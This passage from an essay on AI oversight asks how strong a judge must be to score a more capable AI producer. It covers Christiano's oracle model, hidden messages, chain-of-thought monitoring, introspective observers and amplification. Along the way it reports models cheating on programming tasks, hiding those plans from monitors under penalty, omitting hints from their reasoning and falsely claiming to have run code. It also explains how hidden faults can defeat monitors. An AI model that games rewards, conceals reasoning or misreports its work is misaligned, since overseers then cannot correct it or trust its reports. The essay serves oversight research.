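Such tasks are also the easiest to train AI systems on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easily the solutions can be checked. Developers can sometimes make checking easier by preparing for it, such as by writing an answer key for a math contest or thorough tests for a programming problem.

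Preparation covers only the properties someone thought to prepare for. One of Wei's examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A visitor can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. A judge that scores only what a visitor sees gives the producer no reward for protecting the passwords.

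Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

### When making is easier than checking

The intuition that checking is easier than doing owes a lot to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general.

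Cook's example also works in reverse. Suppose the user wants a 2,000-digit number that is the product of exactly two primes. The producer can pick two 1,000-digit primes and multiply them almost instantly. The judge, which sees only the product, can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but no publicly known method would let the judge determine in a reasonable time whether it has two prime factors or three.

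The judge can simply refuse any number that arrives without its factors. An honest producer already has them, so it can easily comply. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but a judge who wants a program that stops can insist on one with no loops. Asking for obviously good work solves the problem whenever the producer can provide it. Christiano's March 2016 post contains a toy model in which the producer can't make good work obvious.

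### Christiano's oracle model

The producer and the judge can both query an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it gets the answers. Each one's work is measured by the number of queries it makes. The producer receives a string of bits, x, and has to return an output that passes a test for that x, which anyone can run with a single query. The honest way to pass is to try outputs until one works. But if the producer gives the oracle a key, which it can choose at random, the oracle returns an output that is sure to pass. The user places no value on outputs from this shortcut, just as they placed little value on a disguised copy of a painting.

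Suppose x is 10 bits long. The following numbers are worked out from the definitions in Christiano's post:

- Honest search takes about 2^10, or roughly a thousand, queries, because a randomly chosen output has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.
- Cheating takes one query.
- A judge that wants to know whether an output came from the shortcut has to try the possible keys one by one, which takes up to 2^80 queries, or about a trillion trillion.
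- Only about one in a thousand of the outputs that pass is a cheat.

The last number could mislead a judge. If the producer searches at random, a passing output has a 99.9% chance of being good, so a score of 0.999 would be accurate. But a producer that is trying to earn reward doesn't pick randomly among the passing outputs. It can submit a cheat every time and still score 0.999.

To discourage this, the judge would have to find the key often enough to make cheating pay less than honest search. Suppose an output earns 1 if it passes and the judge finds no key, and 0 otherwise. A producer that can afford 100 queries succeeds at honest search only 9% of the time, so the judge has to catch more than 91% of cheats. Since the producer picks its key at random, the judge can do this only by trying more than 91% of all keys. It has to do so for every output that passes, because it can't tell in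 advance which ones are cheats. A producer with a larger budget has less to gain from cheating:

| Queries the producer can afford | Chance that honest search succeeds | Share of keys the judge must try | Time needed at a billion keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 91% | 35 million years |
| 1,000 | 62% | 38% | 14 million years |
| 10,000 | 99.994% | 0.006% | 2,200 years |

Even in the last row, the judge needs about seven quadrillion times as many queries as the producer. A judge that made only a million times as many queries as that producer would find the key about once in 120 trillion attempts. In the earlier security patch example, a one-in-seven chance of finding the flaw was good enough, and a thousandfold advantage in computing power might well have given the judge that chance.

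No fixed ratio would be safe either, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys the judge has to try, while the producer still needs only one query. The judge needs such an extreme advantage only because it sees nothing but the output. If it could also see the producer's queries, it would just have to notice that one of them used the shortcut.

### Which outputs come with a short proof?

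In the two-primes example, the producer could prove that its output was good. In Christiano's model, the key proves that an output is bad, but nothing comparable proves that one is good. The comment on jessicat's entry that contrasted Sudoku with hidden messages sorts the entry's examples by this difference.

In jessicat's partial Sudoku, the rest of the producer's grid proves that its cells are good. Without the rest, a computer could still check the cells of an ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle at once, so the judge has difficulty only with very large grids, for which nobody knows a reliably fast method. If the judge rewards cells only when the rest of the grid comes with them, a producer that made its cells up would have to find a solution that fits them, if one exists.

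Another of jessicat's examples uses a one-way function, which is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, for instance, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the user wants a string that SHA-256 produces from a 103-bit input beginning with 111. The producer picks the other 100 bits and computes the function once. A judge that sees only the output might have to try 2^100 inputs to find one that produces it, but if the producer also shares its input, the judge can check the output with one computation.

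Jessicat then reverses the example, so that the user wants a string that does *not* come from an input beginning with 111. An honest producer can easily pick one at random, because almost any 256-bit string will do, but it has no short way to show that its string qualifies. If the producer cheated and used such an input, that input would prove the cheating, but the producer has no reason to reveal it.

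The cat pictures with hidden messages work the same way. In Taylor and colleagues' version, the producer encrypts the message with a third party's public key and hides the result in the picture's lowest-order bits. Only the third party has the private key needed to decrypt the message, so to the judge these bits look as random as those of a clean picture. The producer could prove that it hid a message by revealing the message and the random numbers it used to encrypt it, since the judge could then repeat the encryption and compare the result with the hidden bits.

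| What the user wants | Short proof that an output is good | Short proof that an output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Cells from a complete Sudoku solution | The rest of the grid | None in general |
| A string made from an input beginning with 111 | The input | None |
| A string not made from such an input | None | The input |
| A cat picture without a hidden message | None | The message and the random numbers |
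| An output found without Christiano's shortcut | None | The key |
| A diet that improves people's health | None | None |

A weak judge is enough when there is a short proof that an output is good, because the judge can withhold reward until it receives the proof and then only has to check it. When there is a short proof only if the output is bad, the producer has that proof but would lose reward by handing it over. Adding a rival system that earns reward for exposing cheats would help only if the rival could find the key. For the diet, more computing power might not help, because the judge needs the result of a trial that nobody has run.

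To get at the incriminating evidence, Christiano suggested training the producer to submit a report with its output, such as a list of the works that a story draws on. The report should be as informative as possible, even when that lowers the story's score. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what form such reports should take in general. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not a hidden message, and reports designed to expose either one wouldn't expose an offense that the developers hadn't thought of.

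When the string must not come from a particular kind of input, Jessicat also considers rewarding the producer for choosing its string in a provably random way. The same idea works in Christiano's model. The judge could pick a random starting point and ask for the first output after it that passes the test. It could confirm the answer by testing about a thousand outputs, which is no more work than the honest producer did. The chance of receiving a cheat would be one in a thousand. The judge would no longer need an advantage over the producer, because the producer would not choose which passing output to submit.

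As jessicat notes, this doesn't seem to extend to very different problems. It depends on a recipe for honest work that leaves the producer nothing to decide, and there is no such recipe for writing a novel. The cat pictures are an intermediate case. The judge could overwrite the lowest-order bits with random bits, which would destroy any message there. But a producer could also hide a message in the pattern of the fur, which the judge can't overwrite without spoiling the picture.

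### When no amount of power is enough

In the examples with a key or a secret input, a judge with unlimited computing power would eventually succeed by trying every possibility. A small change to the cat pictures would make even that judge fail. Suppose the producer and the third party have agreed in advance on a secret string of random bits as long as the message, and the producer combines the two bit by bit before hiding the result. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. The hidden bits are now perfectly random, exactly like those in a clean picture, so the judge can't learn whether there is a message. If it tried every possible secret string, it would find one that decoded the hidden bits into a threat, another that decoded them into a birthday greeting, and one for every other message of that length.

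Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, sorts everything a judge might see into groups whose members look identical to it. Anything the judge works out from what it perceives must be the same for every member of a group, so two outputs in the same group get the same score. If a clean picture and one with a message fall into the same group, no scoring rule can reward the clean one more. Scoring at random doesn't help, because the random choice doesn't depend on the difference either.

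Mahran studies whether tests can reveal that an AI system is hiding its abilities, but several of the paper's conclusions carry over to scoring outputs. A stronger judge helps only if it can draw the particular distinction that matters, which greater strength doesn't guarantee. Adding a judge to a panel helps only if it can tell apart two things that look the same to every existing member, so a hundred copies of one judge are no better than one. A judge that is too weak gets no warning, because an approval looks the same whether or not the judge could have seen a flaw.

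Cryptography also limits judges that have more computing power than the producer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters, which are programs that read a language model's outputs and block the harmful ones. They prove that for every language model there is a modified model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. The modified model takes about as long to run as the original, and the result holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model.

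The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but can't be solved without a long computation. The best-known design requires squaring a number repeatedly, and each step needs the previous result, so a judge with a million computers would finish no sooner than a judge with one. A model can therefore quickly make a puzzle that would take a filter far longer to solve than the model took to run.

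Ball and colleagues apply the theorem to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues, in which one AI system suggests experiments and a more powerful one assesses whether they are safe. This is close to Christiano's setting. Ball and colleagues conclude that the more powerful system may still miss some dangerous suggestions, and they argue that safety can't come from filters without access to a model's internals.

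The theorem is weaker than this conclusion because it shows only that *some* standard of harm defeats every efficient filter, and that standard is chosen for the proof. It doesn't show that a model could disguise the harms people worry about in the same way. A hidden message also does nothing until somebody decodes it, but a bridge with a weak joint can fail without anyone decoding anything. The weakness must therefore be in the design itself, where an engineer has some chance of finding it.

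### Do such cases matter for ordinary work?

Christiano himself called such constructed cases "conceptually possible but outlandish". Ball and colleagues concede that some of the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that cryptographers have learned to take contrived weaknesses seriously. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity.

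The comparison with the Ethereum thieves is limited because they were looking for a way in, whereas an AI system in training changes only in directions that its rewards favor. In the cat example, pictures with and without hidden messages earn the same score, so the producer would need a motive from outside training to start hiding them. In Christiano's model, by contrast, training would favor cheating simply because it saves about a thousand queries. The hidden faults to worry about in ordinary work are therefore those that make a good score easier to get, such as copying a source, inventing a citation or skipping a difficult part of a program.

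Faults like these are usually much easier to expose than an encrypted message. Finding an unknown security hole in a large program can be very hard, because the hole may be anywhere. But once somebody points to it, others can usually confirm it quickly, and if they disagree, they can attack the program and see what happens. Most security holes therefore resemble Christiano's shortcut, in that a bad output has a short proof. Searching for a hole doesn't require trying 2^80 keys, though. Holes tend to follow familiar patterns, so a judge that spends a thousand times as much effort has a real chance of finding one.

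Nobody would notice undetectable faults, so the fact that we haven't seen any is only weak evidence that they are rare. But if they were common, we would also expect to see many faults that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm after someone has pointed them out. Contests in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code give some evidence that such faults are not common, since the tricks in the winning entries tend to be easy to understand once explained. However, those tricks come from human programmers, and a more capable producer might find subtler ones.

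Ordinary judges fail long before they reach these theoretical limits. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their detection rate varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

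A suitable test would have revealed these defects, which no cryptography protected, so the participants needed to know which test to run more than they needed extra computing power. A much stronger judge could make up for not knowing by running every test it could think of, which is like trying every encryption key, but on a smaller scale. The agent that wrote the code might have been able to name the right test straight away.

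## How strong must a judge be if it can see how the output was made?

A judge that can follow how the producer made an output may need only a modest advantage over the producer. In Christiano's oracle model, the judge can spot the shortcut immediately from a list of the producer's queries. If the producer made 10,000 queries, the list has 10,000 entries, so reading it takes no more work than the producer did, however long the key is.

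The list has to be a genuine record, though. If the producer writes the list, it can get an output through the shortcut, leave out that query, and add a few hundred random outputs that it claims to have tried first. Nearly all random outputs fail the test, so the list looks like an honest search, and the judge could rerun every query on it without finding anything wrong. A record of what the producer did is therefore far more useful than the producer's own account, but it is usually harder to get.

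### Why the judge's task shrinks

The producer can choose among many faults, and a judge that sees only the output has to guard against all of them. Christiano argues that a judge that watches the producer think can concentrate on the fault the producer chose. Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a security hole could be, and checking each takes an hour. A judge with only the finished program would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to check them all, while a judge that saw the producer spending extra time on one place could check that place in an hour.

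The same holds for the worthless security patch in the earlier example. If the judge sees the producer trace the unusual input, it can repeat the trace and score the patch 0. The judge then has both the producer's observations and the result of the producer's calculation, as the argument requires.

The judge still has to understand what it sees. Watching the producer read a line of code doesn't help if the judge can't tell why the line matters. The judge therefore needs to be somewhat more skilled than the producer, but it no longer needs to search through everything the producer could have done.

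Christiano also sees this as the main reason for hope in a worse case, in which the output attacks the judge, for example by exploiting a bug in how it evaluates text. A judge that is smarter than the producer and sees some of its thinking might notice the attack coming. Dai objected that the producer may not be thinking about an attack at all. Training tries many variations of the producer and keeps those that score well, so it may settle on one whose thoughts about an unrelated topic happen to trigger a flaw in the judge. The judge would then see no sign of an attack in the producer's thinking.

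Another participant in that discussion suggested that the judge also inspect earlier versions of the producer, and that training resume from the last version the judge could oversee. If developers saved 1,000 versions, and oversight worked up to one version and failed for all later ones, a binary search would find that version in about ten inspections. Dai asked what an inspection would consist of and how anyone could be sure that it caught every attack. The participant agreed that this was the hard part. Dai's objection matters less for plagiarism, because a producer that learned to copy without intending to deceive anyone still draws on the original painting, and a judge that could see this would catch it.

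### Readable models and explainer models

According to jessicat, a judge that sees the producer's thought process can use all the information the producer has. But this requires the judge to understand something about how the producer is built, and jessicat would prefer a solution that assumes less.

One option is to build producers whose workings people can read. Some systems look things up in an external memory or use attention, a mechanism that determines how much weight the system gives to each part of its input. Christiano points out that in those cases the judge can check which artworks the producer looked at. If the producer looked at 12 paintings, the judge has 12 comparisons to make.

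This fails when the producer has memorized a painting during training. Its knowledge of the painting is then spread across its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and no log shows it looking the painting up. Christiano thought that exposing such knowledge would require new techniques. Developers also have to be willing to build readable systems, and they may not be if less readable ones perform better.

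Another option is to train a second model to explain the first. Activation oracles, for example, answer questions about a model by reading its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. Developers can easily check the explainer on facts they already know, such as what text the first model was reading. When nobody can check the facts, training may reward explanations for sounding right. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites two studies from the same year to support its claim that activation oracles are prone to confabulation, giving plausible but invented answers. The explainer also has to learn from the outside what the first model learned in its own training, which gets harder as the first model's knowledge grows.

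### Paying for information

Developers could have the producer, rather than a second model, write the report that Christiano suggested. Christiano considered rewarding the producer with the judge's score plus λ times the report's informativeness, where λ sets how much informativeness counts toward the reward.

We can measure how informative a report is by how far it moves the judge's score. Suppose the user wants an original story. As in the plagiarism example, a disguised copy scores 0.9 if the judge doesn't know the source and 0.1 if it does, so naming the source moves the score by 0.8. An original story scores 0.6, or 0.7 if the producer includes its drafts, so the drafts move the score by 0.1.

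| What the producer submits | Judge's score | Informativeness | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original story with drafts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Copy, source hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copy, source named | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

With the small λ, the producer does best to copy and hide the source. With the large λ, it does best to copy and reveal the source, because a copy gives it more to reveal. No value of λ makes the original story the best choice, since λ would have to be above 2 for the original to beat the hidden copy and below 0.86 for it to beat the copy with a named source.

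With other numbers, a suitable λ might exist. If the judge could expose more than a quarter of the copies without any report, a hidden copy would score less than 0.7 on average, and the original story would score higher even with λ at zero. But that judge would hardly need the reports. Developers also can't test their choice of λ by checking which outputs are copies, because if they could identify the copies, they would just score them lower.

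Developers could require transparency rather than reward it, and base the reward only on the score, but the judge can't tell whether the producer has met the requirement. A copied story with a hidden source looks like an original story with no source to disclose. If the judge insists on drafts, the producer can copy a story and write the drafts afterwards.

The dilemma arises because a single reward trains both the output and the report. Developers could instead use separate signals. The judge would still score the output after reading the report, but that score would affect only how the model chooses outputs, and the report's informativeness would affect only how it writes reports. The model would then not be penalized for naming a source in the report or rewarded for picking an output with a lot to reveal. A copy whose source appears in the report would score 0.1, so training would favor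 the original story.

This works only where the reports are good. Suppose there are ten ways to disguise a copy, and the reports always expose nine of them but never the tenth. The reports would look 90% reliable in a test on an even mixture of disguises, but training would move the producer to the tenth, which still scores 0.9. In the oracle model, a single missing entry in the list of queries has the same effect.

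### Saunders's generalizing explanations

William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposed a different solution. The judge scores the output before it reads the explanation, so a damaging explanation doesn't lower that output's score, but the judge remembers earlier explanations and uses them when it scores new outputs. The judge rewards an explanation only for information that the judge didn't have and couldn't have worked out.

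If λ = 1, a copy with a disguise that the judge has never seen gets a reward of 0.9 for the output and 0.8 for the explanation. The total of 1.7 is more than the producer would get without explaining. When the producer uses the same disguise again, the judge recognizes it and gives 0.1 for the output and nothing for the explanation. An original story would now get more, at 0.6 or 0.7. The producer has no reason to save a disguise for later, because training doesn't reward an output for its effect on later ones.

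A weakness of this approach is that the explanations have to generalize. If the producer explains only that this story copies a certain novel, the judge learns to recognize copies of that novel, and the producer can copy another. With 100,000 novels available, it could collect the 1.7 reward 100,000 times. If the explanation instead shows how the rewriting scheme works, the judge can recognize every copy that uses it. Saunders thinks the judge could do some of the generalizing, by watching more closely for that kind of trick or by searching a trace of the producer's computation for signs of it.

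Saunders lists three further problems:

- Training is much harder, because the producer earns a high reward for each kind of explanation only once.
- The producer may learn a deception before it learns to explain it, and nobody can detect the deception in the meantime.
- Some deceptions may have no explanation that generalizes, and the method does nothing about those.

Saunders hopes that if every deceptive strategy can eventually be explained, the producer will be aligned in the limit. But the scheme also gives the producer a high reward for each new deceptive strategy, much as a software company pays hackers who report security holes. That incentive is tolerable while people treat the outputs as tests, but not if a single bad output can do serious harm.

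### What models write while they reason

Today's language models give a judge partial access to their process, and the judge doesn't need to understand their architecture to use it. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another model can read this text. Some of the text is part of the computation, because the model uses it to keep track of its work, so it can be a better record of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards.

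OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported in 2025 that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger model o3-mini for cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. This fits the idea that a judge doesn't need to be much stronger than the system it judges if it can see how the output was made.

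A model's reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. In a common test, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also uses, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a random option that the model didn't choose the first time. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in only about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

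Researchers disagree about what this test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer, without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might influence which facts the model recalls, while the written argument from those facts still produces the answer. Mentioning the hint doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because a model may mention it while double-checking an answer it reached by other means.

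The omission matters to a judge either way. A plagiarist's notes could describe every choice of color accurately and still not name the painting they copied. *Lie to Me* (2026) credits earlier work with separating faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a judge can learn what it needs from the reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

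Another kind of test interferes with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably didn't depend on the text. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use a broader set of tests. Some change the prompt and test whether a monitor can detect the influence of the change. Others test whether the monitor can work out how the model solved a task, or tell whether the result has a certain property, such as containing a cheat.

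*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between how capable a model is and how monitorable its reasoning is. In one small model, better performance in math went with more monitorable reasoning, while other subjects often showed the reverse. In another, better performance went with less monitorable reasoning in math but more monitorable reasoning in programming.

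### What happens when the reasoning counts toward the score

Baker and colleagues lowered a model's reward whenever a judge saw it planning to cheat. With a little of this training, the model became more capable and better behaved. With too much, it kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped revealing its plans in its chain of thought.

This is the problem with hidden sources again. Suppose an honest solution earns 0.6, cheating with a written plan earns 0.1, and cheating without one earns 0.9. The penalty makes the model less likely to write the plan down, but cheating without a written plan still earns the most. Once the score depends on the reasoning, the model in effect produces its reasoning for the judge, just as it does its output.

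Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. This keeps the reasoning useful for catching misbehavior, but the judge then can't freely use what it learns there to set the reward. Christiano's problem is about setting the reward, so this is a serious limitation.

Developers can weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and what it does even if they leave the reasoning alone, for example by training the model to reason more briefly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to restore the connection with extra training that makes the reasoning more informative about the output. In three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, this training recovered most or all of the loss. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behavior in models without this loss.

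This approach uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) splits the information that the reasoning gives about the output into information about the property the judge cares about, such as whether the output cheats, and information about everything else. Suppose the reasoning provides 3 bits of information about the output, of which half a bit concerns cheating. If training made the reasoning describe the program's layout in more detail, the total could rise to 4 bits without helping the judge detect cheating.

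The researchers therefore assume that this training only adds information, in which case no property becomes harder to judge and at least one becomes easier. The assumption is reasonable for a model that has nothing to gain from hiding information. It is less secure when the model also earns reward from the judge, because revealing the half bit about cheating would then lower its reward.

Judges may also be getting less reasoning to inspect. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but in September its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for the new model. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than that of earlier models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans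 Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes another finding, that in one evaluation telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's finding that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". This may be the more lasting problem. When a model has to write down its steps to solve a task, it leaves evidence, as the producer in the oracle model does when it makes a query. If it can do the same work internally, a judge who reads the text has little more than the output.

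### Asking a model about itself

If the text doesn't contain the relevant facts, a judge can ask the model. But models get little training in describing themselves accurately. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a model falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it.

In that study, the model Qwen3.6-27B has a separate role, called the observer, that only answers questions about what the model does in its ordinary role as an assistant. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to the same internal activity. This resembles the scheme with separate training signals, because the observer's training rewards only accuracy, while other training keeps the assistant's behavior close to what it was.

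Training needs questions with known answers. For some, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's responses to a prompt and asked the observer to predict facts about them from the prompt alone. For others, they instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and asked the observer, which could not see the instruction, to explain the response. A later stage included questions about how the assistant's behavior would change if someone edited the prompt.

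The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect five kinds of behavior it had not trained on. These were giving in to a user's opinion on an ethical question, changing a factual answer when the context seemed dangerous, cheating on programming tasks, making false claims such as having run code, and letting irrelevant values influence a numerical estimate. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random innocent one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

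| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers in its ordinary role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer and the producer are the same network, so the observer is no more powerful, but it did better than a more capable model that saw only the transcript. This is evidence that access can make up for a lack of power. The comparison with the two larger models probably exaggerates the effect. Those two did much worse than the outside model that had no special training, so something besides their lack of access must have held them back.

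The lead also disappeared when the methods could reason at length before giving a probability. The observer then scored 0.823 and a much larger outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that scores were lower in this setting largely because a single stated percentage carries less information than the probabilities inside the model.

The experiment also covered only one model, and its test for cheating had only 40 cases. The assistant answered without written reasoning, so the observer wasn't compared with a judge that reads a chain of thought. It is also unclear whether the observer reports on the assistant's internal states or has just learned to predict its behavior. Prediction would be enough to catch ordinary misbehavior, but it might miss a rare fault that shows up only in the assistant's internal states.

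Training the observer also made the assistant report its own behavior more accurately. The average AUROC when the researchers asked the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, although the assistant had received no reward for accurate reports. The cause is unclear, but the effect suggests that the two roles are not really separate. The researchers think influence could also run the other way, with a misaligned assistant compromising the observer.

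For this reason, they advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because that could teach it to evade the observer. Even at 0.907, the observer rates an innocent case as more suspicious than a bad one about one time in eleven, and training on its reports would favor the kinds of bad output it tends to miss. Developers who follow the advice can still use the reports to catch bad outputs, but the assistant's reward will be based on no more information than before.

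## Where could a judge come from that knows everything the producer knows?

Logs, reports and explainer models each reveal only part of what the producer knows, and training can push the producer toward faults in the part that stays hidden. Christiano's more ambitious idea was to combine people with earlier AI systems into a judge that knows everything the producer knows. Deciding whether such a judge is good enough requires a definition of "knows everything", because the producer may be unable to put its knowledge into words.

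### Ascription universality

Christiano proposed a definition in 2019, in *Towards formalizing universality*. A judge is ascription universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation that it examines. In the post's notation, A is the judge and C is the computation, such as a producer or the training process that creates one. (In Christiano's 2016 game, A was the producer.)

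People can easily learn what the judge believes by asking it questions and taking its answers as its beliefs. The producer may be unable to answer, or may answer falsely, so people have to ascribe beliefs to it in other ways. They might watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and infer how much it thinks a pawn is worth. Or they might ask what the producer's behavior depends on. Suppose it makes a disguised copy of a painting. If the copy would have been different had the original been different, then the producer knows the original in this sense, even if it couldn't name it.

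Christiano requires the judge to be better informed than C under every reasonable method of ascribing knowledge, rather than picking one method as correct. A method is reasonable if it doesn't itself do the hard work of finding the knowledge it ascribes. It would be unreasonable, for instance, to credit a program that answers "yes" to every question with knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Christiano admits that this is the most informal part of the definition.

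"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because even true evidence sometimes misleads. In the security patch example, the scan points to the wrong version of the software one time in ten, and reading it then makes the judge's estimate worse. Christiano instead asks whose beliefs an observer would trust. One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, epistemically dominates another, 𝔼², from the observer's point of view if

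𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every X and every Φ, where

- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are tables that give an expected value for every quantity. Here they hold the judge's beliefs and the producer's.
- 𝔼, without a number, stands for the expectations of the observer, such as a developer deciding whether to rely on the judge.
- X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as the true value of an output.
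- Φ is any simple fact about the two tables, such as "the judge's estimate is about 0.95 and the producer's is about 0". The vertical bar means "given that".

In other words, no matter what the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best guess about X is what they expect the judge to believe. The judge in the patch example fails this test because it could value the targeted patch at about 0.95 while the producer knew it was worthless. A developer who knew both estimates and how the producer reached its own would expect a value near 0. If the judge had also found the flaw, the developer would learn nothing more from the producer's estimate.

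No fixed judge can dominate every computation, because some computations have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of judges, in which A[C] is the judge for C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. A[C] depends only on how complex C is in the idealized version, but in the practical version it can also use C as a hint, for example by reading the activations of the network it judges.

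A universal judge doesn't have to understand everything about how a producer works, or be able to design one. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a simple formula to data. Running the regression is much easier than choosing the formula by hand, but the resulting formula probably contains no knowledge that the person running the regression lacks.

The definition also requires the observer to trust the judge over their own beliefs, which is a weakness. A commenter pointed out that this is impossible if the observer has just thought of a random number, because the judge would have to know that number. Christiano accepts that a universal judge must know every fact the observer knows, and hopes that a better definition will remove this requirement. Until then, one could at most conclude that the engineers who built a system expect it to serve its users well, and users with different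 beliefs might disagree.

### Why such a judge would be enough

Suppose the judge scores each output with its own estimate of the true value, and the producer submits a₁ instead of a₂ because a₁ scores higher. The developers trust the judge's estimates over the producer's and their own, so they must expect a₁ to be better. The producer has therefore made the choice they would want.

The earlier argument about ideal Bayesian reasoners required the judge to have all of the producer's evidence, and it failed because the producer could also learn things by calculating. Epistemic dominance covers what the producer learns that way too, since it applies to whatever one can reasonably say the producer believes, however it came to believe it. In the plagiarism example, the producer knows which painting it copied, so a universal judge knows too. The judge therefore gives the copy 0.1 instead of 0.9,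 which is lower than the honest attempt's 0.6.

The conclusion is about what developers should expect, and their expectations can be wrong. A producer might rely on an assumption that seems silly to the judge but turns out to be true. Training also tries so many variations of the producer that one may fool the judge by luck. Christiano therefore thinks the judge should be better informed than the whole training process, including the selection among variations, not just the resulting producer.

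Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, gave a further reason for this. A training process might search for ways to betray its developers and store the results in the network as a fixed table of responses. Nobody would say such a table has beliefs, so a judge could be better informed than the finished network and still miss what the search had found.

The argument also covers only the outputs that the judge scores. A producer might behave well until it sees that someone has factored a particular enormous number, and then behave badly. The producer may not "know" in any useful sense that it will do this, so a judge that knows everything the producer knows would have no warning. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, and solving it might require searching for inputs that would make the producer misbehave.

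### Amplification and ALBA

Christiano proposes building the judge by amplification, in which a person gets help from many copies of an existing model. To check a novel for plagiarism, for example, the person could have thousands of copies each compare a chapter with an older book, then combine their answers. In Christiano's idealized version, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), a person can ask questions of copies of themselves, who can ask questions of further copies, and so on.

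ALBA, a scheme that Christiano proposed in 2016, repeats this to train a series of increasingly capable models:

1. A person scores the outputs of a model that is weaker than they are, and training uses the scores as its reward.
2. The person calls on many copies of that model. Together they form a stronger judge than the person alone.
3. This team scores the outputs of a second model during training. The second model can become more capable than the first, as long as it stays somewhat behind the team.
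4. The person calls on many copies of the second model to judge a third, and so on.

No judge has to be vastly stronger than the model it judges. Suppose that a team of copies of a model is ten times as strong as a single copy, and that a judge has to be five times as strong as the producer. The team can then judge a new model twice as strong as the last, so after ten rounds the newest model is about a thousand times as strong as the first. If a judge had to be 20 times as strong as the producer, each new model could be only half as strong as the last. Real abilities don't reduce to one number, but the example shows how the scheme depends on both ratios.

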